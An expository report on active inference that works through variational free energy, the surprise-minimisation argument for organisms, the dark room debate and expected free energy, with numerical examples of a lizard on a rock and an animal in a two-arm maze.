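# Expected free energy as a prior over action sequences

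## Generative models, surprise and variational free energy

Active inference is a theory of perception and action from theoretical neuroscience, which Karl Friston and colleagues have developed since the late 2000s. It holds that an agent perceives by inferring what caused its sensations, and acts by making its predictions about its sensations come true. The theory grew out of the free energy principle, which Friston and colleagues put forward in 2006 and which describes any self-organising system as if it minimised the variational free energy of its sensory states. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, argues that the two, which writers often conflate, can be separated, since one can work out what an agent should predict about its future sensations without appealing to the free energy principle.

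In the theory's account of planning, the agent has a belief about its own actions before it sees the evidence. It believes that it will probably carry out the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy, a score that depends on the consequences it predicts. Whether this prior belief must take that form, and what we could learn about agency if it did, depend on a few definitions from probability theory.

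### Outcomes, hidden states and the model that links them

An outcome (o) is what the agent observes. A hidden state (s) is the condition of the world that produces the outcome, and the agent has to infer it. In an example from *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020), an agent near a source of heat senses warmth, which is the outcome, and has to infer the temperature of the source, which is the hidden state.

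A lizard sits on a rock with its eyes shut. The rock is either in the sun or in the shade (the state, s), and the lizard's skin feels either warm or cool (the outcome, o). Before feeling anything, the lizard considers sun and shade equally likely, so its prior, P(s), is 0.5 for each. It will feel warm with probability 0.9 if the rock is in the sun and 0.1 if it is in the shade. These conditional probabilities, P(o | s), make up the likelihood.

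The product of the two is the generative model, a joint probability distribution over outcomes and states:

P(o, s) = P(o | s) P(s)

Such a distribution is called a generative model because one can use it to generate made-up data, by drawing a state from the prior and then an outcome from the likelihood for that state. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, stress that it is a model of how the environment produces sensations, not of the organism. The lizard does not have to think about any of this. Kenny notes that the literature uses "belief" and "probability distribution" interchangeably, and that most of the "observations", such as those from the gut or the joints, never reach consciousness.

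Now the lizard feels warm. The joint probability of sun and warmth is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and that of shade and warmth is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Their sum is the total probability of warmth, P(o) = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, dividing each joint probability by P(o) gives the posterior, P(s | o), which is the distribution over states given the outcome. The posterior is 0.9 for sun and 0.1 for shade.

Statisticians call P(o) the model evidence because it measures how well the model as a whole predicted the data. Its logarithm, ln P(o), is the log model evidence, and −ln P(o) is the surprise. For the warm lizard, the surprise is −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). Surprise in this sense is a property of an outcome under a model, and the animal need not feel startled.

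Two further quantities compare and describe distributions. Entropy is average surprise:

H[P] = −Σ P(x) ln P(x)

It is zero when one possibility is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The lizard's prior has an entropy of 0.693 nats and its posterior 0.325, so feeling warm has removed about half of its uncertainty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

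KL[Q ‖ P] = Σ Q(x) ln (Q(x) / P(x))

The divergence of Q from P is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P are identical. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In the lizard example, the divergence of the posterior from the prior is 0.368 nats, while that of the prior from the posterior is 0.511 nats.

### A computable bound on surprise

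With two states, computing P(o) takes one addition. In a realistic model, it requires summing the joint probability over every possible configuration of the world. *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* gives the example of a taster who, to find the probability of a citrus aroma, would have to sum over all combinations of grape, region, winemaking technique and other factors. Twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million combinations. The exact posterior also requires P(o), since Bayes' rule divides by it.

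Variational inference, which Gottwald and Braun trace to work by Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp in 1993, replaces the sum with a search. The agent holds some approximate belief Q(s) and adjusts it towards the posterior. One would like to minimise KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)], but that expression contains the very posterior the agent cannot compute. The way out is to substitute P(o, s) / P(o) for P(s | o). The term ln P(o) does not depend on s, so it comes out of the sum:

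KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)] = Σ Q(s) ln (Q(s) / P(o, s)) + ln P(o)

The first term on the right is the variational free energy, F. It contains only Q, which the agent holds, and the joint distribution, which is the generative model. Rearranging gives

F = −ln P(o) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)]

and since the divergence is never negative, F is never below the surprise. The two are equal exactly when Q is the posterior. (In machine learning the same quantity appears with its sign reversed, as the evidence lower bound.)

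For the warm lizard, suppose first that Q stays at 50/50, as if it had felt nothing. Then

F = 0.5 ln (0.5 / 0.45) + 0.5 ln (0.5 / 0.05) = 1.204 nats

If Q moves to the exact posterior of 0.9 and 0.1, F falls to 0.693, which is the surprise. The difference of 0.511 is the divergence of the 50/50 belief from the posterior. Heins's *Computing the variational free energy in categorical models* runs the same kind of calculation for a less reliable signal, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and lowers F by computer in small steps. F starts at 0.916 and ends at 0.693, when Q reaches the posterior.

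The search reduces computation only if Q comes from a family of simple distributions, such as one that treats the features of the world as independent. The true posterior may lie outside that family. If it does, even the lowest F the search can reach is greater than the surprise, and, as Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge, the agent generally cannot know by how much.

The name comes from thermodynamics, where free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy. F has a similar form: the average of −ln P(o, s) under Q, minus the entropy of Q. The likeness is only formal, and Kenny complains that Friston's early papers blurred this point and confused many readers. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, add that F measures the error between a distribution and a reference function, here the generative model at the observed outcome, and that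 one could design many other measures with the same minimum. We therefore learn rather little from the fact that something minimises a variational free energy until we know what the reference is.

### Accuracy and complexity

Splitting the joint distribution into likelihood and prior gives a second way to write F:

F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − Σ Q(s) ln P(o | s)

The divergence of Q from the prior is called the complexity. The sum after it, without its minus sign, is called the accuracy. It is the log probability of the outcome given each state, averaged over Q. For F to be low, the agent's beliefs must explain the outcome well without moving further from the prior than the outcome warrants. The table gives values for three beliefs the warm lizard might hold, in nats and rounded to three decimal places.

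| Belief in sun / shade | Complexity | Accuracy | F | Excess over surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | −1.204 | 1.204 | 0.511 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.368 | −0.325 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.693 | −0.105 | 0.799 | 0.105 |

The lizard that becomes certain of the sun has the most accurate belief of the three. However, it has a higher free energy than the lizard that still gives shade some probability, because one warm sensation doesn't justify moving so far from its prior.

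Complexity here measures how far a model's beliefs move from the prior, regardless of the model's size. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) points out that a model with many parameters has zero complexity if its beliefs stay at the prior, so a small model whose beliefs move a long way is more complex.

### Changing beliefs and changing outcomes

Parr and Friston describe two ways an agent can improve the fit between its model and its data. It can revise its beliefs, which is perception, or act on the world to change the data it receives. Strictly, only action can lower surprise, although accounts of the theory often present both as doing so.

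The reason is clearer if the lizard has a different prior, with probability 0.8 on sun. According to the theory, a lizard's model would favour sun because warmth is one of its characteristic states, the conditions in which lizards usually live. Warmth now has probability 0.74 and a surprise of 0.301 nats; coolness has probability 0.26 and a surprise of 1.347. If the lizard feels cool but keeps its prior as its belief, F is 1.863. Revising the belief towards shade can lower F to 1.347 but no further, because the outcome has already happened and changing Q cannot alter the probability the model gave it. Perception has reduced only the gap between F and surprise.

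Heins writes that minimising F with respect to Q forces the surprise down, but in the notebook's own numbers the surprise is 0.693 both before and after. (An agent that learns, and so changes the model itself, can change the surprise the model assigns. That is a slower process than perceiving.)

Suppose instead that the lizard crawls to another rock and feels warm. The surprise of its new sensation is 0.301. Inference could not lower the surprise, but action did, because the lizard left the 0.8 unchanged and changed its circumstances to match. A forecaster who did this would be cheating, but this is how active inference explains action. It requires the model to include probabilities that work less like forecasts than like standards to meet.

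### Outcomes that have not occurred

The lizard can't plan by computing F for each possible action and choosing the lowest, because F is a function of an outcome, and the outcomes of future actions have not occurred. According to Kenny, an agent could assign a variational free energy to an action if it could foretell the sensory consequences.

Parr and Friston show what goes wrong in the algebra. Planning needs a generative model that runs over several time steps and includes the agent's actions. Writing π for a sequence of actions, the model is

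P(o, s, π) = P(π) × P(first state) × P(each later state | the state before it, π) × P(each outcome | its state)

with one factor for every time step. The factor P(π) is the prior over action sequences, and the dispute about expected free energy is a dispute about what belongs there. For a given π, the free energy is a sum over time steps. Each past or present step contributes complexity minus accuracy. A future step has no outcome to be accurate about, so only its complexity remains, the divergence between the agent's beliefs about the coming state and what the model predicts for it under π.

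The remaining complexity term doesn't help the agent choose between actions. Suppose the cool lizard is sure that crossing to the next rock will put it in the sun and that staying will leave it in the shade. In both cases its beliefs about the future match its model's predictions, so complexity is zero and F is the same. Complexity can differ between actions when a simplified Q cannot closely follow the model's transitions, but the difference still reflects how well the beliefs match the predictions, not whether the lizard ends up warm. Parr and Friston call the resulting beliefs about action "unsatisfying" because these beliefs leave out the agent's knowledge that outcomes will become available.

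The obvious way to extend variational free energy, F, into the future is to average over the outcomes the agent predicts. Expected free energy is one such average, but *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) shows that F can be extended in other ways.

### Action sequences, contingent plans and the softmax function

So far π has stood for a fixed sequence of actions, which is how Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) define a "policy" in *Active inference*. In reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to maximise reward, a policy is instead a rule that maps each state to an action. To avoid confusion, this report uses "action sequence" for a fixed list of future actions and "contingent plan" for a rule that chooses each action according to the state reached or the outcomes seen so far. The two coincide when the agent looks only one action ahead, as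 Sajid and colleagues note.

Over longer horizons they can differ considerably. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, describe a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage, and a safe alternative route that carries a penalty. If each side is blocked half the time, "enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" each fail half the time. "Enter, then take whichever passage is open" always succeeds, provided the agent can see the obstacle once inside. An agent that scores only fixed sequences may therefore refuse the short route. Replanning after every observation doesn't fix this, because the agent must decide whether to enter before it sees the obstacle, and at that point it is still comparing fixed sequences.

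An advantage of fixed action sequences is that there are fewer of them than contingent plans, in which each action can depend on all the outcomes so far. With two actions, two possible outcomes and three steps, there are 8 fixed sequences and 128 contingent plans.

Once each sequence has a score, the agent needs to turn the scores into probabilities, and active inference does this with the softmax function. It takes a list of numbers, exponentiates each one, and divides by the total so that the results sum to one. Where lower scores are better, as with free energies, one puts a minus sign in front:

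P(π) = exp(−γ × score of π) / Σ exp(−γ × score of each sequence)

The constant γ, the precision, sets how sharply the probabilities respond to the scores. If two sequences have scores of 1 and 2 nats, the better one receives probability 0.731 and the worse one 0.269 when γ is 1. When γ is 4, the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.018, and as γ grows further, the probability of the single best sequence approaches 1. When γ is 0, both sequences receive 0.5 whatever their scores. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. As long as γ and the scores are finite, every sequence has a nonzero probability.

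## Characteristic states and the claim that organisms minimise surprise

A score for action sequences needs some standard of which outcomes are good for the agent. For the lizard, that standard was its prior of 0.8 on sun, and probability theory does not say where the 0.8 comes from. Friston and colleagues derive such numbers from an argument about what it takes to stay alive. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, gave an early version of the argument, and Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, worked it out at length. It runs as follows:

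1. A living thing persists, which means that it keeps the traits of its kind.
2. So, of all the states it could be in, it occupies a few with high probability and the rest hardly ever.
3. So the probability distribution over its states has low entropy.
4. Entropy is the long-run average of surprise.
5. So a living thing behaves as if it were minimising surprise.

Suppose we sort human body temperature into three bands, with probabilities of 0.98 for normal, 0.01 for too cold and 0.01 for too hot. The entropy of this distribution is 0.11 nats, compared with 1.10 if all three bands were equally likely. The normal band has a surprise of 0.02 nats and each of the others 4.61. Over 1,000 hours, a typical body spends 980 hours in the normal band and 20 outside it. If we add up the surprise for each hour, the normal hours contribute 20 nats and the others 92. The average surprise per hour equals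 the entropy, 0.11 nats, and more than four-fifths of the total comes from the 2% of hours spent outside the normal band.

To persist, a system must counteract the random disturbances that scatter its states. Friston and Ao imagine many copies of an agent, each a point in the space of possible states. They describe this cloud of points with the Fokker–Planck equation, which gives the change in a probability density when its points both jitter and drift. If there is only jitter, the cloud spreads and its entropy rises. If the drift carries the points back as fast as the jitter scatters them, the density stays the same and the system is at steady state. An animal's actions, such as sweating or moving into the shade, are part of the drift.

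Friston and Ao then define the value of a state as its log probability at steady state, or negative surprise, and prove that the drift never lowers value. They derive this value from the density that the motion itself produces, so the proof does not show what animals want. A marble in a shaken bowl also behaves as if minimising surprise in this sense, because it has a steady-state density and, between shakes, rolls towards the places where it is most often found.

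### Averages over time and over individuals

We can estimate the probability that a rabbit is asleep by following one rabbit for a long time and recording how often it sleeps, or by observing many rabbits at one moment and recording the fraction asleep. Equating entropy with the long-run average of surprise requires the two methods to agree, an assumption known as ergodicity. Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018), who use the rabbit example in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, call the assumptions behind this agreement mild, as do Parr and Friston.

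The assumptions behind this claim are fairly strong for animals. The distribution over states must stay the same over time, and every individual must eventually visit the same states in the same proportions. Suppose half of a lizard population lives on a sunny cliff and half in a shaded ravine, and no lizard moves between them. At any moment half the lizards are warm, so the entropy of temperature across the population is 0.693 nats. Each lizard stays at a single temperature, so the entropy over its own life is zero. Although the population is at steady state, we cannot infer the average over one life from the average over individuals.

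*A tale of two densities* (2019) takes the ergodic assumption to mean that a system must have robust features that one can measure more than once. This is easier to accept but too weak for the purpose, because the two averages still differ however often one measures each of these lizards.

### Growth, migration and death

Friston and Ao say that an agent's density cannot change over time, because the density defines the agent. By that standard, a tadpole and the frog it becomes are different agents. If a single distribution covers the whole life cycle, and the animal spends half its life with gills and half with lungs, each condition has a probability of 0.5, so an adult frog with gills is no more surprising than one with lungs. Another option is to use a separate distribution for each stage. In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), Friston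 assumes only "locally" ergodic behaviour, which fits this second approach. This weaker assumption is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the animal ever passes from one stage to the next.

Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) raise a more radical difficulty in *What Drives the Brain?*, arguing that organisms reorganise themselves in ways that nobody can state in advance. If so, nobody can list the possible states, so the distribution over them cannot be defined.

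Migration is a smaller problem for the claim that organisms minimise surprise. A swallow's position varies by thousands of kilometres over a year, but its food supply varies less than it would if the bird stayed put. Friston and Ao allow for such cases when they point out that a set of characteristic states can be small in volume but complicated in shape. The swallow does show that entropy depends on which variables we measure, and the fact that swallows persist doesn't determine which ones we should use.

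Death is a further problem, because the long-run average is formally a limit as time goes to infinity, and no animal lives that long. An animal with one chance in a thousand of dying each day has less than a 3% chance of being alive after ten years. As time goes to infinity, the fraction it spends alive goes to zero, so its true steady state is death, and the entropy over "alive" and "dead" is zero. The argument therefore has to concern the distribution over states while the animal lives. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* (2019) makes this explicit by defining a surprising event as one that is improbable given that the creature goes on surviving. But part of the conclusion then follows from the condition alone, because living animals will be found in survivable states whatever they did, or failed to do, to stay there.

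### Whose distribution?

The argument involves two distributions. One consists of the frequencies with which an observer would find the organism in each state; call it R. The other consists of the probabilities that the organism's own model assigns, P. The average surprise of a system that visits states with frequencies R, when P supplies the probabilities, is

−Σ R(x) ln P(x) = H[R] + KL[R ‖ P]

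It equals the entropy only if R and P are the same.

The difference can be large. Let P be the healthy distribution, with 0.98 on the normal band, and suppose a body spends 98% of its time too cold and 1% in each of the other bands. Its entropy is 0.11 nats, the same as a healthy body's, because entropy depends on how unequal the probabilities are and not on which state has the largest. Its average surprise under P is 4.56 nats. A low average surprise under the right P can therefore show that an organism is doing well, but a low entropy can't, since a corpse also has a very stable temperature.

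Average surprise under P is lowest, at 0.02 nats, when body temperature always stays in the normal band. A healthy body, whose temperatures follow P, averages 0.11 nats. Strictly, then, a healthy body does not minimise surprise under P, because that would require a more constant temperature than any healthy body has.

There are several accounts of why R and P might agree. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish the generative process, which is how the world produces observations, from the agent's generative model, and they expect action and learning to bring the two closer. Friston and Ao get agreement by assuming that action removes, on average, the difference between the motion the agent predicts and the motion that occurs. In other writings, Friston describes the organism itself, including its body, as the model. R and P may then coincide by definition, but in that case saying that the organism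 expects to be in these states adds nothing to saying that it is usually in them.

The states are also hidden, so the most an animal can do is keep its sensations unsurprising, and this may not keep the states themselves within bounds. Friston and Ao show that the two are equivalent if the mapping from states to sensations is smooth and one-to-one, with the same sensitivity everywhere. In their 2009 paper, Friston and colleagues say more cautiously that steady sensations are necessary but not sufficient for steady states, and they assume that natural selection has equipped animals with senses that carry as much information as possible. Some such assumption is needed because sensations can be steady when states are not, just as a thermometer stuck at 37 °C gives the same reading for every patient.

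### From typical states to preferred ones

So far the argument describes at most where organisms are usually found. Active inference requires something stronger, a preferred distribution that encodes what the agent wants as what it expects, and that the agent acts to bring about. Bruineberg and colleagues explicitly move from the descriptive statement that adaptive agents occupy their characteristic states with high probability to the normative statement that occupying those states is sufficient for being adaptive. Their example is a body that works best at around 37 °C, for which a reading of 29 °C or 41 °C would be both very surprising and a sign of danger.

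Other papers equate an agent's characteristic states with its preferences in passing. Da Costa and colleagues mention the steady-state density to which a system returns after a disturbance, and add in brackets that this density is the agent's preferences. They define a preference as something an agent believes it is likely to work towards. According to the 2009 paper, rewards are "just sensory states that are visited frequently".

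Three claims run together here:

- People are usually found at about 37 °C.
- People, or their brains, assign a high probability to being at about 37 °C.
- People act so as to be at about 37 °C.

An organism may usually be in a state, expect to be in it, and work towards it. All three are plausible for body temperature, but none follows from another. Someone with chronic pain is usually in pain, and may well expect to be tomorrow, without working towards it. A Pacific salmon swims upriver to spawn in one short season at the end of its life, although spawning is, by frequency, among the most surprising events in that life.

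A defender can answer that the relevant probabilities come from evolution, not from one animal's experience. Animals that expected survivable states, and acted on the expectation, would have left more descendants than animals that expected something else. This hypothesis about how evolution built brains is reasonable and would explain the salmon, but it doesn't follow from the fact that organisms persist. An animal might keep its temperature steady by reflexes that involve no expectations. All later claims about preferences in active inference depend on this step, as do the attempts to derive expected free energy from the physics of steady states.

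The simulation in the 2009 paper shows that one can build an agent in which the step holds. The task was to park a car on a hillside too steep for its engine, so the car first had to back up the opposite hill to gather speed. Friston and colleagues chose a desired distribution, peaked at the parking place, and designed a training environment with extra forces that carried the car there. The agent went through 16 trials in this environment with its own actions switched off, and learned to expect the motion it had undergone. When the researchers removed the extra forces and switched action on, the car reversed up the opposite slope and drove to the parking place, because its actions cancelled the difference between the motion it sensed and the motion it expected. It still reached the parking place when they added a disturbing force like a strong wind.

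Here the agent came to expect the states it had visited often in training, and then pursued them. But the researchers had chosen those states. Had the training forces carried the car somewhere else, the same procedure would have taught it to aim there. The researchers acknowledge that the biological case is different. They say it would be tautological to call an organism's equilibrium optimal, whereas an engineer has to specify the equilibrium a robot should reach.

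### The dark room

In 2009 Friston and colleagues wrote that their friends invariably asked why organisms that minimise surprise don't find a dark, quiet room and stay in it. They replied that this was "a nice description of going to bed", but that nobody can stay there indefinitely, because dehydration or low blood sugar eventually sets in, and these states are surprising.

The fuller reply of 2012 is written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston answers by distinguishing the entropy of sensations from their average surprise under a model. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.02 to darkness and silence. In the dark room its sensations never vary, so their entropy is zero, but their surprise is 3.91 nats at every moment, and the animal can lower it by leaving. For a cave-dweller whose model gives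 the same sensations a probability of 0.95, the surprise is 0.05 nats. Friston points out that such animals exist and stay in caves.

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, conclude that the dark-room problem rests on a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". But the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has raised the problem again, and *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives the same answer: surprise depends on the model, and models differ between species and individuals.

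That answers the objection as stated, but the answer depends entirely on the 0.02. Thornton pursues this problem in the 2012 conversation. If we may attribute any model we like to an agent, then "agents reduce surprise" is true by definition. If we may attribute none, so that probabilities are just the frequencies of raw sensations, agents should head for the dark room. Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football match, all of which minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. A pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. One robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline, and another finds the blob unsurprising and does nothing. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees.

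Friston replies that selection settles which model survives, since only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment. Clark is not convinced, because many species live in the same forest and it isn't clear why one of them would be optimal. Without the restriction to a given environment, a simple creature that expected darkness and lived in a cave would beat anything that lived in a forest. Friston grants that the principle of minimum surprise is a tautology, in that "agents that frequent unsurprising states are in those states frequently", and compares it to the tautology in natural selection, where the fit are those that survive. He thinks the account of how organisms minimise surprise is not tautological, because it says that they bound surprise with free energy and so have to infer the causes of their sensations.

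### Hunger, optimism and curiosity

In 2020 the psychologists Sun and Firestone revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem*, directing it against predictive processing, a wider family of theories on which the mind's core aim is to minimise the error of its predictions. Following the philosopher Colin Klein, they observe that hunger in a dark room is not surprising, because one can predict very well that one will get hungrier and then die. An agent that learns would soon come to expect hunger, and the error would vanish even if the agent did not eat.

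The agent will leave the room, then, only if it keeps predicting that it will be fed despite evidence to the contrary. Sun and Firestone doubt that human predictions persist in this way. People who are fasting or on hunger strike, or who learn that the water is unsafe, revise their predictions about eating and drinking. One could add an exception for each case, but after enough exceptions the "prediction" only describes what people do. Sun and Firestone compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's explanation that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that such an explanation fits any behaviour. Sun and Firestone think "We leave because we predict that we won't stay" has the same fault.

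Two groups replied. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that agents must be optimistic to act at all, and that how much evidence changes a prediction depends on the prediction's precision, which is the agent's confidence in it. Some predictions about the body, such as adequate blood sugar, have high precision from birth. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision. They say the theory is testable because once we specify an organism, its niche and the initial expectations that follow from its conditions of survival, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. This would answer the charge of triviality if someone wrote down the initial expectations before looking at the behaviour, but their short letter doesn't do so for any organism.

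Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, appeal to curiosity instead. An agent that wants to avoid surprise over a long period has to learn how its world works, and it can't do that in the dark, so it will accept more surprise now to have less later. The information-gain term in expected free energy favours this kind of exploration. One advantage of this reply is that it needs no special belief about dark rooms. Seth and colleagues concede that it may not explain the details of riding rollercoasters or reading poetry, and they describe the free energy principle as a framework, not itself a testable hypothesis.

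Sun and Firestone reply in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that people would still leave the dark room even if it had a drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs, so that every expectation about survival was met. They argue that curiosity isn't enough to explain such behaviour without a stated time horizon. People replay a favourite song from which they have nothing left to learn, and a terminally ill patient may take a long-postponed trip with little future in which to use the knowledge. They also object that we can't say which predictions are optimistic until we know what the person wants, although prediction was supposed to replace desires in the explanation.

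They add a case that the other side had not considered, in which someone on the way to a party predicts that they will drink too much and asks friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions are self-fulfilling, this person should drink even more, and the friends, who now expect it too, should help them do it.

Active inference can handle the drinker if it distinguishes the outcomes the drinker forecasts under each course of action from the preferred distribution. A drunken evening is likely under "go alone" and unlikely under "ask friends to watch", and the preferred distribution gives it a low probability whichever the drinker chooses, so the drinker asks. This seems the right answer, but accepting it means granting much of Sun and Firestone's argument, because the preferred distribution has the mathematical form of a belief but functions as a desire. We may be able to infer roughly what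 it contains for blood sugar or body temperature from an organism's conditions of survival, but for the patient's last trip we would have to ask the patient.

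## What expected free energy measures

Expected free energy, G, combines an agent's forecasts and its preferences into one score for each action sequence. Friston, Rigoli and colleagues set it out in *Active inference and epistemic value* (2015). In *Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025), Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré describe the assumption that agents minimise G as a modelling postulate, comparable to decision theory's assumption that agents maximise expected utility.

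For a single future time step, the definition is

G(π) = Σ Q(o, s | π) [ln Q(s | π) − ln Q(s | o, π) − ln C(o)]

where the sum runs over every pair of an outcome and a hidden state. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the action sequence under consideration.
- Q(s | π) is the agent's prediction of the hidden state if it carries out π. The agent gets it by starting from its current belief and applying its model of how actions change states.
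- Q(o, s | π) is its prediction of outcome and state together, which equals P(o | s) × Q(s | π). Summing this over states gives Q(o | π), the predicted outcomes.
- Q(s | o, π) is the belief about the state that the agent would hold after carrying out π and observing o, by Bayes' rule.
- C(o) is the preferred distribution over outcomes.

For a longer sequence, G is the sum of the scores for each future step. Some papers, including *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* (2020), reverse the sign and have the agent maximise G.

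The literature often writes the preferred distribution as P(o), which is also the symbol for model evidence. Parr and Friston (2019) went further and equated the two. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) object that an agent's preferences need not match its model's predictions, and they separate a "forecast" distribution from a "target" distribution. This report writes the forecast as Q and the target as C.

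### Food in one of two arms

A hungry animal stands at the start of a maze. Food is in the left or right arm with equal probability. The animal gets food with probability 0.9 if it enters the correct arm and 0.1 if it enters the wrong one. It can also visit a cue place, where a sign always shows which arm is correct, or stay where it is and observe nothing, which counts as a blank outcome. The hidden state consists of the food's location, which the animal doesn't know, and the animal's own position, which it knows.

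The animal's log preferences are +3 for food, −3 for no food, and 0 for the blank and for each of the two signs. We turn these into a probability distribution by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, e³ + e⁻³ + 3 = 23.135. This gives food a preferred probability of 0.868, no food 0.002, and each of the other three outcomes 0.043. On the log scale, dividing by 23.135 subtracts 3.141 from every preference, so −ln C(o) is 0.141 for food, 6.141 for no food, and 3.141 for each of the other three.

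We can now split G in two ways. The first puts the two terms about states together. The average of ln Q(s | o, π) − ln Q(s | π) is the divergence of the belief after the outcome from the belief before it, averaged over predicted outcomes, so

G(π) = −Σ Q(o | π) ln C(o) − Σ Q(o | π) KL[Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π)]

The first term is the expected negative log preference. Its negative is called extrinsic or pragmatic value, and Sweeney and colleagues identify it with expected utility, taking ln C(o) as the utility of an outcome. The second sum is the information gain, or epistemic value. It has a minus sign, so the more the animal expects to learn, the lower the score.

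An animal that enters either arm expects food half the time, so its expected negative log preference is 0.5 × 0.141 + 0.5 × 6.141 = 3.141. The value is the same for going to the cue place or staying at the start. The options are therefore equal on preferences, and the choice depends on information gain. Reading the sign at the cue place removes all of the animal's uncertainty about the food, a gain of 0.693 nats. Entering an arm would move its belief from 50/50 to 90/10 or 10/90, a gain of 0.368 nats, and staying would give it no information.

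For the second split, we rearrange Bayes' rule to get Q(s | o, π) / Q(s | π) = P(o | s) / Q(o | π). Substituting this into the definition replaces beliefs about states with probabilities of outcomes:

G(π) = KL[Q(o | π) ‖ C(o)] + Σ Q(s | π) H[P(o | s)]

The first term is risk, the divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. The second is ambiguity, the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the animal knew the state. The table gives both splits in nats.

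| Option | Expected negative log preference | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the cue place | 3.141 | 0.693 | 2.448 | 0 | 2.448 |
| Enter either arm | 3.141 | 0.368 | 2.448 | 0.325 | 2.773 |
| Stay | 3.141 | 0 | 3.141 | 0 | 3.141 |

The cue place has the lowest G. If the animal goes there and the sign points left, the left arm then offers food with probability 0.9 and has a G of 0.741, compared with 5.541 for the right arm and 3.141 for staying or reading the sign again. The animal has nothing more to learn about where the food is, so the choice depends only on its preferences.

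### Reading the four terms

It is tempting to read risk as the part of G concerned with goals and ambiguity as the part concerned with knowledge. The table doesn't support this, because the cue place and the start differ only in risk, although the animal likes a sign and a blank equally. Sweeney and colleagues derive both splits from three quantities, which makes the reason clear:

G = expected negative log preference − entropy of predicted outcomes + ambiguity

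Grouping the entropy with the first quantity gives risk, while grouping it with the last gives negative information gain. The entropy is therefore part of both risk and information gain, and *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* concludes that exploration and exploitation overlap. The cue place has a lower risk than the start because the animal predicts two equally likely signs there and only a blank at the start.

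The name "ambiguity" can also mislead, because ambiguity is low whenever the state fixes the outcome, even if every state fixes the same one. Staying at the start has no ambiguity, for example, but the blank observed there reveals nothing about the food. This conflicts with Sweeney and colleagues' statement that low ambiguity means observations reliably reveal their hidden causes.

We can see what ambiguity contributes by changing the example slightly. Suppose the animal sees a coin toss if it stays, and its log preference is 0 for both heads and tails. The extra outcome raises every expected negative log preference to 3.184. Staying now has the same risk as going to the cue place, 2.491, because both offer two equally likely outcomes that the animal likes equally. But the toss has an ambiguity of 0.693 and the sign has none, because knowing where the food is helps to predict the sign but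 not the toss. The animal therefore still prefers the sign by 0.693 nats. Without the ambiguity term, it would have no preference between the two.

Risk also differs from the ordinary idea of wanting the best outcome, because it is zero when the predicted outcomes match the preferred distribution, not when the best outcome is certain. An option that guaranteed food would have a G of 0.141. A lottery could instead produce the five original outcomes in exactly the preferred proportions, with a hidden ticket number fixing which one the animal gets. Its risk and ambiguity would both be zero, so G would be zero, and the animal would choose it over guaranteed food even though it gives food only 87% of the time. Splitting G into preferences and information gain leads to the same choice. The lottery is 0.402 nats worse than guaranteed food on preferences, but the animal expects to gain 0.543 nats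 of information about the ticket.

Because G adds preferences and information in the same units, the strength of the preferences determines how much food a nat of information is worth. This didn't matter in the original example because the options were tied on preferences. Suppose instead that the animal thinks the food is in the left arm with probability 0.6. The left arm then has the lower G, 2.306 compared with 2.468 for the cue place, so the animal enters the left arm at once, with a 42% chance of finding no food. If we weaken the log preferences for food and no food to +1 and −1, G is 1.291 for the left arm and 1.133 for the cue place, so the animal reads the sign first. When G is computed only one step ahead, it includes the value of the sign's information but not the food that information would help the animal find on the next step.

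### When every state is equally noisy

Engineers often describe a system with a linear Gaussian model, in which the outcome is a linear function of the state plus normally distributed noise. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021) show in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models* that if the noise has the same variance in every state, ambiguity is constant, because knowing the state always leaves the same uncertainty about the outcome. G then ranks actions exactly as risk alone does, favoring the action whose predicted outcomes diverge least from the desired ones. Control theorists call this rule KL control. The result holds however the states change over time, as long as the outcomes depend on them in this way.

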